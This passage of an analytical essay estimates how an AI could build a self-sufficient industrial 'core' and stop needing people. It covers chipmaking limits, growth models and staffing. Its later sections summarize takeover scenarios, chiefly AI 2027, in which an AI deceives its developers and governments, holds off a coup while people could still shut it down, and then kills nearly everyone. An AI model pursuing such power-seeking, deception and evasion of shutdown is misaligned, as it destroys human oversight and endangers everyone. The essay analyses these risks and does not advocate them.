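| A100 (7-nanometer process) | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
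| V100 (12-nanometer process) | 8 times | 3.4 times |
| Modern design at 90 nanometers | About 90 times | About 20 times |
| Modern design at 500 nanometers | About 66,000 times | About 300 to 1,000 times |

The silicon estimate for 500 nanometers is based on the Pentium Pro, a 1995 Intel processor with features of that size. The H100 packs about 5,500 times as many transistors into each square millimeter and runs about 12 times as fast, so the old process needs 5,500 × 12 = 66,000 times as much silicon for the same computing power.

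Power depends on the energy that each transistor uses when it switches, which is proportional to

C × V²,

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor and its wires store at a given voltage) and V is the voltage. C grows roughly with a feature's length, which is about √5,500 = 74 times greater. Modern chips run at around 0.8 volts, while a Minimal Fab chip that Yokogawa made in 2021 worked at 1.7 to 3 volts. The ratio is therefore between 74 × (1.7 ÷ 0.8)² and 74 × (3 ÷ 0.8)², or about 330 and 1,040.

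With A100s, a one-megawatt core could do a little over half as much computing as with H100s. That is a modest loss in exchange for avoiding the most complicated machine in the industry. But the plant would still be enormous. It would need lithography machines that shine light through water to sharpen the image, and ASML dominates that market too. XenoSpectrum mentions a report that a Chinese company has started mass-producing these machines, at five a year, while ASML plans to ship 130 in 2026.

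With 500-nanometer chips, the same core could do the work of about two H100s at most, but Hyperstack needed 32 of them to run Kimi K3. Matching one H100 would take 54 square meters of silicon, or about 570,000 half-inch wafers. At Hara's claimed speed, Minimal Fab would need more than a year to process them, and no improvement in its reliability would close a gap this large.

Coarse chips could still be useful elsewhere in the core. Motors, inverters and battery chargers contain power transistors with large features, and a half-inch wafer has room for one fairly large transistor. Sensors and simple motor controllers don't need fine features either. A small production line could therefore make some electronics for robots and solar power while the AI kept running on stored accelerators.

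### Could electron beams replace EUV?

Byrnes has suggested that robots could build many electron-beam machines instead of EUV ones, accepting that they would be far slower and cost more. An electron-beam machine draws a pattern directly on the resist, much as a pen draws on paper. The time it needs for one layer is

t = D × A × c ÷ I,

where D is the electric charge that each square centimeter of resist needs, A is the area, c is the share of the area that the beam has to draw, and I is the beam's current.

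A fast resist needs about 30 microcoulombs per square centimeter, and a beam fine enough for advanced chips carries around one nanoampere. If the beam has to draw half the surface, each square centimeter takes

30 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 15,000 seconds, or a little over four hours.

A standard wafer has an area of 707 square centimeters, so an electron-beam machine would take 123 days to write one layer. An EUV machine can expose about 200 wafers an hour, or one every 18 seconds. Matching that rate would take almost 600,000 electron-beam machines.

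Companies that make masks already use machines with hundreds of thousands of beams, which together carry about one microampere. One of these machines would cut the time to three hours per wafer, but it would still take 600 of them to match one EUV machine, and their beams are a little too wide for the finest features. The Dutch company Mapper spent 18 years developing a many-beam machine for writing directly on wafers, but went bankrupt in 2018.

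A small core needs far fewer chips than the world market does. The solar-powered core has 47 servers with 376 accelerators. At IBM's failure rates, it would lose about 11 to 28 accelerators a year if each failure involved only one. Each Nvidia B300 contains roughly 136 square centimeters of silicon, most of it in stacks of memory chips. If 20 layers needed the electron beam, one machine would take

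136 × 15,000 × 20 = 41 million seconds, or 1.3 years,

to write the chips for one accelerator. Between 15 and 36 machines could therefore keep up with the failures if every chip worked, or twice as many if half of them had fatal flaws. Doubling the number of accelerators in a year would take almost 500 machines. So Byrnes's suggestion looks reasonable for maintaining a small core and poor for expanding one.

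The calculation covers only the writing, and the core would also need machines for all the other steps. The beam would have to stay aligned to within a few nanometers for weeks, and nobody seems to have made a chip with tens of billions of transistors this way. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* reports that Rapidus, a new Japanese company, had connected more than 200 machines by June 2025, around when it started its first test wafers. An advanced process may therefore need a couple of hundred machines even at very low output.

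Fab2, an American startup, is trying to mass-produce small electron-beam chip plants. It makes its own pumps, valves, vacuum chambers and lithography machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*. Co-founder Sam Zeloof made chips with features of about 300 nanometers in his parents' garage as a teenager. A growing core would need a factory that makes chip plants as one of its important parts.

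Fab2's progress is hard to judge. The company says it has a 120,000-square-foot headquarters in Austin and a 30,000-square-foot factory in nearby Lockhart. But the Taiwanese news report *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部 奧斯汀成美半導體新據點* (商傳媒, 2026) says that state records show only the conversion of a much smaller warehouse and that a local official denied there was a factory in Lockhart.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

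Even a complete set of machines might be useless without people who know how to run them. In his debate with Cotra, Lee noted that thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings one machine needs to avoid a certain problem, so he thought restarting the plants could take decades if every chip worker vanished.

Cotra replied that AI would already have learned this knowledge or could rediscover it. She pointed out that AI companies want more chips than they can get from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones. That gives them a strong reason to automate whatever slows the building of new plants.

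Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable but wasn't sure that automation would help much. He suspected that machines already do most of the routine work in a chip plant and that people are there mainly to fix the machines. If he is right, the remaining jobs are those that depend most on unwritten knowledge, and an AI could learn them only by watching or doing many repairs.

Minimal Fab offers some support for Cotra. AIST put the technical information and operating procedure into software, and JAXA says the system requires no special skills. The engineer who made its chip was a circuit designer and did not run chip plants. However, Yokogawa had to adjust the process to repeat it in its own laboratory. 永田 also notes that Minimal Fab makes too few chips for the usual statistical quality checks. A core that made a dozen accelerators a year would have the same problem.

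Rapidus shows how quickly a new company can acquire advanced know-how when experts help. It was founded in 2022 and started building its plant in September 2023. Its first EUV machine arrived in December 2024, and by July 10, 2025 it had working transistors of the newest "2-nanometer" type, according to Converge Digest. But it has IBM's support (Jacobs, 2026, *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans*), and mass production is not due until 2027. *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026), from Japan's economy ministry (METI), shows about 2.9 trillion yen (around $19 billion) in government funding and investment through fiscal 2027.

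Older technology also takes time to set up. A plant in Singapore processed its first sample wafers after 22 months of construction, according to Evertiq's *VSMC opens its first 12-inch fab in Tampines, Singapore* (2026). A closer match to Lee's thought experiment is in Arai, Japan, where Tower Semiconductor is reviving a plant that closed in 2022. Tower expects it to be ready for production in late 2027, according to James's *Tower Semiconductor revives shuttered Panasonic-era fab in $3 billion Japan photonics expansion* (2026). The plant will make a different product, so part of the delay comes from new equipment.

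All three companies could hire experienced engineers and call the makers of their machines, so their schedules of two to five years are closer to a minimum for today's methods than a test of Lee's estimate. An AI working alone might need much longer, and however intelligent it was, it would have to wait for the result of each experiment. A wafer typically spends about three months in a leading-edge plant, which allows only about 80 complete trials in a row over 20 years. Rapidus processes wafers one at a time to learn faster, and it had transistor results 12 days after the first wafers entered its plant. At that pace, an AI could run about 600 trials of the transistor steps in 20 years, and it would learn more by running several wafers in parallel.

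### How long a stock of chips could last

The AI could survive this wait on a small stock of spare accelerators. At the highest of IBM's failure rates, the one-megawatt core would need about 560 spares over 20 years. Their main processors would fit on about 20 standard wafers. Rapidus plans to make 25,000 wafers a month, so 20 would be just over half an hour of its plant's output. Even if each spare came with an eighth of a server, the stock would weigh about 12 tons, compared with 590 tons for the solar panels and batteries.

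Wear could raise the number of replacement accelerators the core needs each year. If every accelerator lasted only five to seven years, as AI Impacts estimates, the core would use 54 to 75 a year. At that rate, a store of 10,000, which a single large data center could supply, would in theory last 130 to 190 years.

The spares would probably go bad before the AI used them all. Engineers restored an Apollo guidance computer in 2019, about 50 years after it was made, so some chips can last for decades. But its circuits were far larger than those in a modern accelerator, which also has thousands of tiny solder joints that can corrode or crack. Storing the spares in cold, dry nitrogen might keep them usable for several decades, and the AI could test a few each year to see how fast they were aging.

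Growth would use up the stock of chips much sooner. A one-megawatt core could run about 700 H100s. If it could salvage the equivalent of 50 million, it could double about 16 times, reaching a power demand of 65 gigawatts. If it doubled every year, it would run out of chips after 16 years. It would then need roughly 7 to 10 million replacements a year to stay the same size, so an AI that needed time to learn chipmaking would do better to stay small.

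## A model of heavy industry run entirely by machines

The designs for self-copying factories start with a short list of machines and add whatever is missing. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, started instead with a modern economy, which already makes nearly everything. His series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) models the US economy with robots and computers in place of all the workers, and without the industries that do not help to make more machines. He found that the remaining industries could double in size about once a year with today's production methods.

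### From purchase records to a growth rate

Binder used input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder's summary of the series, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US tables are for 2017 and include about 400 industries. Other government data cover how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

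The method is easiest to follow with a single industry that makes everything, including its own machines. For each dollar of goods it produces in a year, it uses up a dollars of materials and energy, spends d dollars replacing worn-out machines, and needs k dollars' worth of machines in place. If it turns everything left over into new machines, it grows at the rate

g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k.

Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses 60 cents of materials, spends 10 cents on replacements and needs 50 cents' worth of machines. That leaves 30 cents a year for new machines, so the growth rate g is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g, or about 14 months.

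With 398 industries, a, d and k become tables of numbers, A, D and B. One entry in A, for example, is the value of the steel in each dollar's worth of cars. Steel mills cannot outgrow the power stations that supply them for long, so in the long run all the industries have to grow at the same rate. That rate satisfies

(I − A − D) v = g B v,

where v lists the output of each industry and I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. Only one mix of industries solves this equation with every output positive. Its g is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

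The table gives Binder's revised growth rates per year. Factories that run around the clock grow faster because they get more output from the same machines. The figures for round-the-clock operation still allow for maintenance stops.

| What the model includes | Today's working hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Robots and computers that the economy has to build | 0.56 | 0.79 |
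| Costlier mining and energy as well | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Construction delays as well | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Even the lowest of these rates would double the economy in about a year and a half. Other rich countries' tables give similar results. An AI without people could reinvest everything, because it would have no consumers to supply.

Labor hardly slows growth in this model because Binder expects robots and computers to be cheap. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000. If it replaces labor at $30 an hour and works nearly all the time, it pays for itself in six weeks. He also assumes that one eight-GPU server can handle the mental work of about 130 workers. The earlier estimate for Kimi K3 is similar. At one decision per robot per minute, one server could direct 11 to 37 robots, and each robot works as many hours as four people, so the server would replace roughly 50 to 160 workers.

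In Binder's results, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computers lowers the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 at today's working hours and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. This makes it hard to accept his claim that such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

Delays matter more as growth gets faster, because materials tied up in an unfinished factory could have been producing something else. If machines that would otherwise grow at rate g₀ start work only after a delay of L years, the actual rate g satisfies

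g = g₀ × exp(−gL).

With g₀ at 0.79 and a delay of six months, g is about 0.59. Binder's full model gives 0.58 for the same delay.

Older production methods would allow faster growth. Binder ran the calculation on US tables going back to 1947 and found that the maximum rate had more than halved since then. Over those decades, companies replaced workers with machines, which saved wages but left each factory with more equipment for a growing economy to copy. If robots make labor cheap, simpler factories with more robots and less specialized machinery become the better choice. By combining old and new methods and assuming less durable equipment, Binder reached rates between 1 and 2 a year. Simpler factories should also have fewer kinds of parts, which would suit a core.

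All these rates assume that AI can do every job, so they cannot show whether or when it will. Vasco Grilo, who shared an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), commented that the analyses show such growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

### How a small automated sector could outgrow the economy

Nobody has an economy made up only of the right industries, so Binder also asked how long it would take to build one. In his simplest version, investors set up an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The rest of the economy produces Y a year and gives the sector a fixed share, s. The sector's capital, K, then grows by

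dK/dt = gK + sY.

Multiplying both sides by exp(−gt) and rearranging gives

d/dt [K × exp(−gt)] = sY × exp(−gt).

The sector starts with nothing, so adding up both sides from time 0 to time t gives

K × exp(−gt) = (sY/g) × (1 − exp(−gt)),

and therefore

K(t) = (sY/g) × (exp(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If it takes c dollars of capital to produce a dollar a year, this happens when K = cY, at

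t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s).

The United States has roughly three dollars of capital for each dollar of GDP, so c is about 3. It invests about 13 percent of GDP in buildings, equipment and other physical capital. If all of that went to the automated sector and g were 0.6, output would double in 4.5 years. If only 0.1 percent of GDP went there, doubling would take 12.5 years. Binder gives about five and about twelve years for these two cases. Cutting the investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only eight years because the share of GDP invested, s, appears inside a logarithm.

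The same formula shows how quickly the sector could outgrow its need for investors. The ratio of what the sector adds to itself each year to what it receives from outside is exp(gt) − 1. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, the sector's own contribution overtakes the outside one after 14 months and is 19 times as large after five years, at which point the sector would seem to lose very little if the investors disappeared.

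But the formula counts only dollars, so it assumes full closure. A sector that still had to buy its chips from outside would look almost independent, even though it would stop growing without them.

Binder's more detailed model covers 71 industries, and people in it continue to receive what they consume today. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to expand because power stations need so much capital. With factories running around the clock and no construction delays, electricity output takes 2.4 years to double and another 1.4 years to double again. With a half-year construction delay and only half of GDP invested, these times rise to 4.3 and 2.3 years.

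Tearing down existing buildings and machines for their materials would save a few months at most. Binder's reasons are that people are using most of them and that much of what people own is housing, which is of little use for making factories. If everyone were gone, only the second reason would still apply, and household demand for electricity would disappear. An AI would gain more from keeping the existing power stations running than from taking houses apart, but it would need robots in place to run them.

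### Which industries and jobs remain

The fastest-growing economy consists mostly of industries that make equipment and buildings. The table compares some of their shares of total output.

| Industry | Share today | Share at fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
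| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | Not counted | 1.4% |
| Data centers | Not counted | 0.5% |

The first six industries grow from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. Restaurants, schools, hospitals and law firms almost vanish. Robot factories and data centers together make up less than 2 percent, so in this model, a growing core would look much more like an industrial district than a data center.

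Binder then used O*NET, a US government database of occupations, to work out what people do in the industries that remain.

| Kind of task | Share of the labor |
|---|---|
| Tasks that need no body, such as records and coordination, or that nobody needs to do anymore | About 53% |
| Operating vehicles, cranes and other machines | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% |
| Work that needs movement and manual skill | 33% |

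An AI could do much of the first group from a data center. For the second and third, it would mostly need sensors and controls on existing machines. Half of the manual work takes place in factories, where builders can arrange everything to suit robots. Another 32 percent is outdoors, and the remaining 18 percent is installation, maintenance and repair. This last category is only about 6 percent of all the labor, but Binder considers it among the hardest to automate because every breakdown is different and often happens in a cramped space.

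Binder guesses that if companies had to automate everything today, with AI as capable as people, they still couldn't automate a few percent of the tasks. His main examples are connecting parts by touch where a camera cannot see and threading floppy cables through a machine. He does not think this would matter much in a world with people. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This argument fails for a core without people, because a factory that cannot fit the cables cannot finish a machine, however quickly it makes the other parts.

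### How long a power source takes to pay back its energy

Energy sets a separate limit on growth. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it must run to produce the energy that was used to build it. If a solar farm used all its electricity to build more solar farms, and nothing else were scarce, its capacity would grow at a rate of

1 ÷ energy payback time.

Binder calculated this for an economy powered by ordinary solar panels. The payback time is 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the whole economy grows at only 0.48 a year. Steel limits growth much less, because the steel industry can make the steel needed to copy itself in 19 days.

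A separate estimate for solar power with batteries gives a growth rate of 0.45 a year, but it includes only four hours of storage. A reader objected that this was far too little, and Binder agreed. The one-megawatt core described earlier needs 18 hours just to get through the night, so it would grow even more slowly.

Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, a 25-year panel would spend nearly all its life as a tiny part of the power supply. Binder therefore designed a system that has to last only one year. Its panels are thin plastic film, unrolled on the ground and held down with steel staples. They weigh about 100 grams per square meter, a hundredth as much as ordinary ones. Batteries that make iron and then rust it store power for the night, and aluminum lines carry power 1,000 kilometers.

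For each watt of continuous power, building the panels takes 0.154 megajoules, the storage 0.174, and the cables, converters and long-distance line 0.572. The payback time is

900,000 joules ÷ 1 joule per second = 900,000 seconds, or about ten days.

Binder also counted the energy needed to build the factories. A factory that lasts for decades normally spreads this cost over a huge amount of output, but in a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have not made much yet. Their average age is 1/g, so the faster the growth, the more factory energy each watt has to repay. The growth rate then satisfies

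g × (T + gS) = 1,

where T is the payback time without factories and S measures how much energy the factories add. With T at 10.4 days and S at 154 square days, g is 0.054 a day, and power capacity doubles in 13 days. Construction delays raise this to 16.

Nobody has built such a system. The film needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and developers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. The rest of the economy would also grow far more slowly than the solar farms. In a version of the model without offices and other things that only human workers need, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 a year to about 1.5.

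Short-lived panels suit a core that can make its own replacements. In the winter sunlight assumed for the one-megawatt core, about four tons of film would replace 400 tons of ordinary panels, but the core would need four more tons every year. A core that can only install spare parts would do better with ordinary panels, which it could leave in place for 25 years.

### Why the model has no smallest size

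*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the same maximum growth rate for an economy that starts from today's industry and for one built from scratch. The equation doesn't depend on size, so if a list of outputs v solves it, v divided by a million does too. A very small economy would therefore double as fast as a continent's.

The seed model sets no minimum size for an investment. If someone invested one dollar a year in an automated sector that grows at a rate of 0.6, then under the model's formula the sector would match the whole $30 trillion US economy in 53 years. In reality, a dollar would buy only a few of a steel mill's bricks, which can't make steel.

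Binder's solar design relies on the same assumption. It allows 13 grams of steel tower per kilowatt for each kilometer of long-distance line, which is reasonable for a line that carries gigawatts. At that rate, a one-megawatt line would get only 13 kilograms of tower per kilometer. A single real tower at that voltage weighs several tons. A small core could avoid the problem by being built next to its panels.

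The factories would be harder to avoid. The aluminum cell in Binder's design weighs about 200 tons with its foundations and uses around 1.4 megawatts, more than the entire one-megawatt core. It makes 810 tons of aluminum a year. Smaller cells are possible. The first commercial ones, in the 1880s, were tiny by comparison, but they used two to three times as much electricity per kilogram of aluminum.

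Steel, plastic and glass plants have similar problems.

- **Steel.** The smallest mills that compete today melt scrap and make around 300,000 tons a year. A foundry can melt a ton at a time, but it loses more heat per ton and cannot roll wide sheets. Making steel from ore takes more equipment.
- **Plastic.** A modern plant for ethylene, the raw material of most of the plastic in Binder's film, makes about a million tons a year. The one-megawatt core would need under three tons of plastic for its film, less than two minutes of that output. A laboratory can make ethylene from alcohol, but only slowly and with much more equipment per kilogram.
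- **Glass.** A typical flat-glass line makes about 600 tons a day and runs without stopping for more than ten years, because cooling damages the furnace. Half a day's output would cover all 18,750 ordinary panels of the one-megawatt core. Small furnaces can melt glass in pots, but making large, flat sheets that way takes much more work.

None of these is an absolute minimum. A smaller plant usually works, but it needs more material, energy and labor for each ton it makes. Engineers often estimate that a chemical plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. This is partly because a tank's capacity grows with the cube of its width but the area of its walls only with the square, so a small tank needs more steel for each liter it holds.

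This rule can be added to the growth formula. If plants have 1/n of their present capacity, each dollar of yearly output needs n^0.4 times as much capital. Let w be the share of the capital that wears out each year. The growth rate falls from g to

(g + w) ÷ n^0.4 − w.

The table starts from Binder's rate of 0.79 and assumes that 10 percent of the capital wears out each year.

| Plant capacity compared with today | Capital per unit of output | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
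|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| One-tenth | 2.5 times | 0.25 | 2.7 years |
| One-hundredth | 6.3 times | 0.04 | 17 years |
| One-thousandth | 16 times | −0.04 | Never |

In the model, growth stops when plants are about 240 times smaller than today's. Below that size, machines wear out faster than the economy can replace them. The exact number isn't reliable, because the scaling rule behind it fits tanks and furnaces much better than machine shops, which can be made smaller by using fewer lathes. But the model does show that a core can be too small to grow even if it can make every part.

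The best design for a core may combine small machine tools with a few large furnaces and chemical plants. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that smaller things are faster to build, and notes that bacteria copy themselves faster than larger organisms do. One reason it gives is that small objects have more surface for their volume, so they can take in more material for their weight. But the extra surface also makes a small furnace lose heat faster. Even Feynman, who made the Autofac small for speed, expected it to get its steel from a much larger mill.

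One steel mill gives a rough idea of how large such a core might be. At typical prices, 300,000 tons of steel is worth about $200 million. Primary metals make up 6.7 percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. If half of that is steel, an economy just large enough to use the mill's output would produce

$200 million ÷ 0.0335 = about $6 billion a year,

counting sales from one industry to another. This is less than a five-thousandth of US output on the same basis. At US productivity, it would take the work of about 26,000 people, and 2,000 robots working around the clock could do the manual third.

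But $6 billion spread over 398 industries is only $15 million each, about the output of one ordinary American factory. The United States has nearly 300,000 factories, largely because each makes only a few products. A core with 398 factories would have to run on far fewer kinds of goods. It also could not afford today's chip industry, since one leading-edge chip plant costs more than twice what the whole core would produce in a year.

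The input-output tables don't show this problem because they combine many products into one industry. One reader of the series thought advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year. Binder doubted it because chips make up a small share of the capital, but he accepted that he could be missing obstacles within larger industries.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions

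In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people an AI would still need if robots did most of the work. Cotra suggested that millions of robots and a few thousand people might be enough. She said the people would not need special skills, because they could wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee agreed that such a society could exist a decade or more before robots could replace people completely, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. He was unsure of the number and later said it might be millions or hundreds of millions.

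They also disagreed about timing. Cotra thought it more likely than not that AI would be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His middle estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

Binder's robot numbers are closer to Cotra's view. With factories running around the clock, his model has more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation becomes possible, and hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Lee expected going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots to take 10 to 20 years. If companies make 10,000 humanoids a year now and double production annually, as in Cotra's example, they will need 11 years to reach 20 million a year. Binder's model reaches large numbers sooner because a large part of the economy's investment moves into machinery as soon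 as AI can do the work. Binder also assumes that the robots are durable, which Lee doubts.

Even with enough robots, the number of people still needed would depend on how much of the work robots can't do. Suppose an AI's infrastructure takes the work of 30 million people, in line with the tens of millions that both Cotra and Lee think it needs today. If robots can't do 3 percent of that work, as Binder's guess suggests, 900,000 people would still be needed. To reduce that to 3,000 people, robots would have to do all but one of every 10,000 hours of work.

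These figures assume that people can go straight from one job to the next. But as Lee objected, the leftover jobs are scattered around the world. If robots do 99 percent of each person's job but the person still has to stay nearby for the rest, the number of people does not fall. If people could move between jobs without losing any time, the same 1 percent would take only 300,000 people. So the number of people needed depends on how many places the work is in, as well as how much of it is left.

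Covering one post day and night takes about four people working 40 hours a week. If each of 300,000 factories needed one person on site at all times, that alone would take about 1.3 million people. A core with 398 plants, staffed the same way, would need fewer than 1,700. Cotra's estimate of a few thousand people is therefore plausible for a compact core with few products, but an AI that depended on today's scattered industry would probably need at least hundreds of thousands.

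To outlast people, a core would need to eliminate the last of these jobs too. Like SoftBank and Microsoft's researchers, Binder proposes designing equipment for robots, which is much easier in a new plant than in an old one.

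## How a core could come to exist before any conflict

An AI would not need to build a core if people had already built one. Binder's seed model shows how quickly a small automated sector could outgrow its investors, but somebody has to want such a sector first. In several published scenarios, companies and governments build it to make money and keep up with their rivals.

### The robot economy in AI 2027

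In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a fictional history of the next few years with two endings. In the bad ending, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses AI to develop better AI. By mid-2028 its system, Agent-5, is far more capable than any human expert. Its developers do not know that Agent-5's real aim is to gather power for the AI that designed it.

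The robot economy grows out of an arms race. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and a Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, waive regulations there, and let AI plan the factories. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay. Agent-5 directs their construction work in detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, though some of the factories make consumer goods or weapons.

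By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month. At first they rely heavily on the ordinary economy for supplies, metal from human-run mines and old equipment to reuse. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the robot economy to need its own materials and energy once it is as large as the human one. By then, its factories will have made the mining robots and solar panels to provide them.

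In late 2029, people realize they are obsolete. A few still trade with the robot economy, for example by collecting old machines for scrap. The robots fill the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, and in mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone because people are in its way.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster with trade. One of their reasons is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons. This is weak evidence, because the plant assembles steel, glass and chips that other factories made, and a self-copying system would have to include those factories too. Binder's model includes them and still gives doubling times of 10 to 18 months, so the one-year estimate is reasonable if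 AI can do every job.

Chip production is a larger gap in the story. In the scenario's 2027, the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say little about how the robot economy would start making its own chips.

In this story, people probably lose their last chance to control the AI in December 2027, about two years before it stops needing their labor. Agent-5 could attempt a coup then, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it mostly follows the rules and waits. The AI's dependence on people keeps them alive for another two and a half years but does not keep them in charge.

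### What its authors have revised

According to the notes by Kokotajlo and Lifland, *AI 2027* showed roughly the most likely course of events, but its authors' median dates for human-level AI were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030 over the following nine months, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

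The forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this milestone when its developer would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

By August 2026, the group estimated that real progress was at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)). It also expected somewhat slower progress after the automated coder, because developers have to retrain their models to benefit from new methods. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, although the scenario had predicted that it would do so in mid-2026.

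At 75 percent of the scenario's original pace, counted from April 2025, factories would reach a million robots a month in spring 2030, and the AI would stop needing people in mid-2031. But the comparison behind that figure mostly concerns software. The scenario's robot economy does not begin until 2028, so that part cannot yet be compared with real events.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that humanoid robots become able to do most manual work and that demand for them surges at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. In *AI 2027*, production reaches 12 million robots a year two years earlier.

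The scenario differs from Denain and Rivière's case because its robots are not all humanoids and a superintelligent AI, rather than ordinary managers, runs the factories. Even so, a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. The scenario therefore seems to reach its robot numbers too early, even if the AI arrived on schedule.

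### Gaining power first or directing workers first

Turchin's scenario needs a less capable AI. The AI gains power in one country and then has robots build robots there for about a year. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, he deliberately assumes that neither superintelligence nor molecular machinery is possible. He expects the AI to use humanoid robots mainly to operate machines built for people, so it would not have to replace every factory.

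Turchin's AI faces more obstacles than Agent-5. It might be attacked, and other AIs might gain power elsewhere while it was still building. *AI 2027* avoids both problems because the two strongest countries build robots at the same time, with public support, and their AIs secretly make a deal. Turchin's AI would also have to make its chips and everything else within one country. Like Cotra, he notes that an AI could rule while people still worked for it.

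Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought describe a more gradual route in *The industrial explosion*. AI improves faster than robots do, so at first it directs human workers. They estimate that better instructions could double each worker's output, better management could triple a firm's output, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double the workforce. Multiplied together, these give a twelvefold increase in physical output, which they round down to tenfold.

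Robot factories come next. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate to about a year, mainly because rapid growth requires building new factories, which costs much more than using existing ones.

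They also expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes n doublings, and the first ones take a year each, the total time is

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2n years.

In theory, the number of robots would become infinite after 2 to 10 years, but growth would run into physical limits before then. Davidson and Hadshar think that machines built on a very small scale might eventually double in days or weeks.

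During the period of AI-directed labor, AI could seem more self-sufficient than it was. It would be running most of industry, and output would be soaring, but the work would still depend on human hands. If everyone died, industry would stop about as soon as it would today. However, workers' cameras and microphones would record how they did their jobs. Those recordings could bring self-sufficiency closer by helping to train robots, and they would capture some of the unwritten knowledge that Lee thinks would take decades to recover.

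### What companies had built by late 2026

According to Denain and Rivière, companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. Counts for the first half of 2026 differ widely. The first three in the table come from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), and the last comes from *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026).

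| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| A Chinese industry alliance | More than 30,000 from Chinese makers |
| The head of a Chinese industry body | More than 40,000 from China |

The lower counts fit better with what the two largest makers report. AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Unitree had made about 18,000 by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). These two companies have about three-quarters of the market, so if 40,000 humanoids shipped in half a year, they would have shipped about 30,000 of them, out of the roughly 38,000 they had ever made. The highest count may include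 robots on wheels, which Unitree leaves out of its figure.

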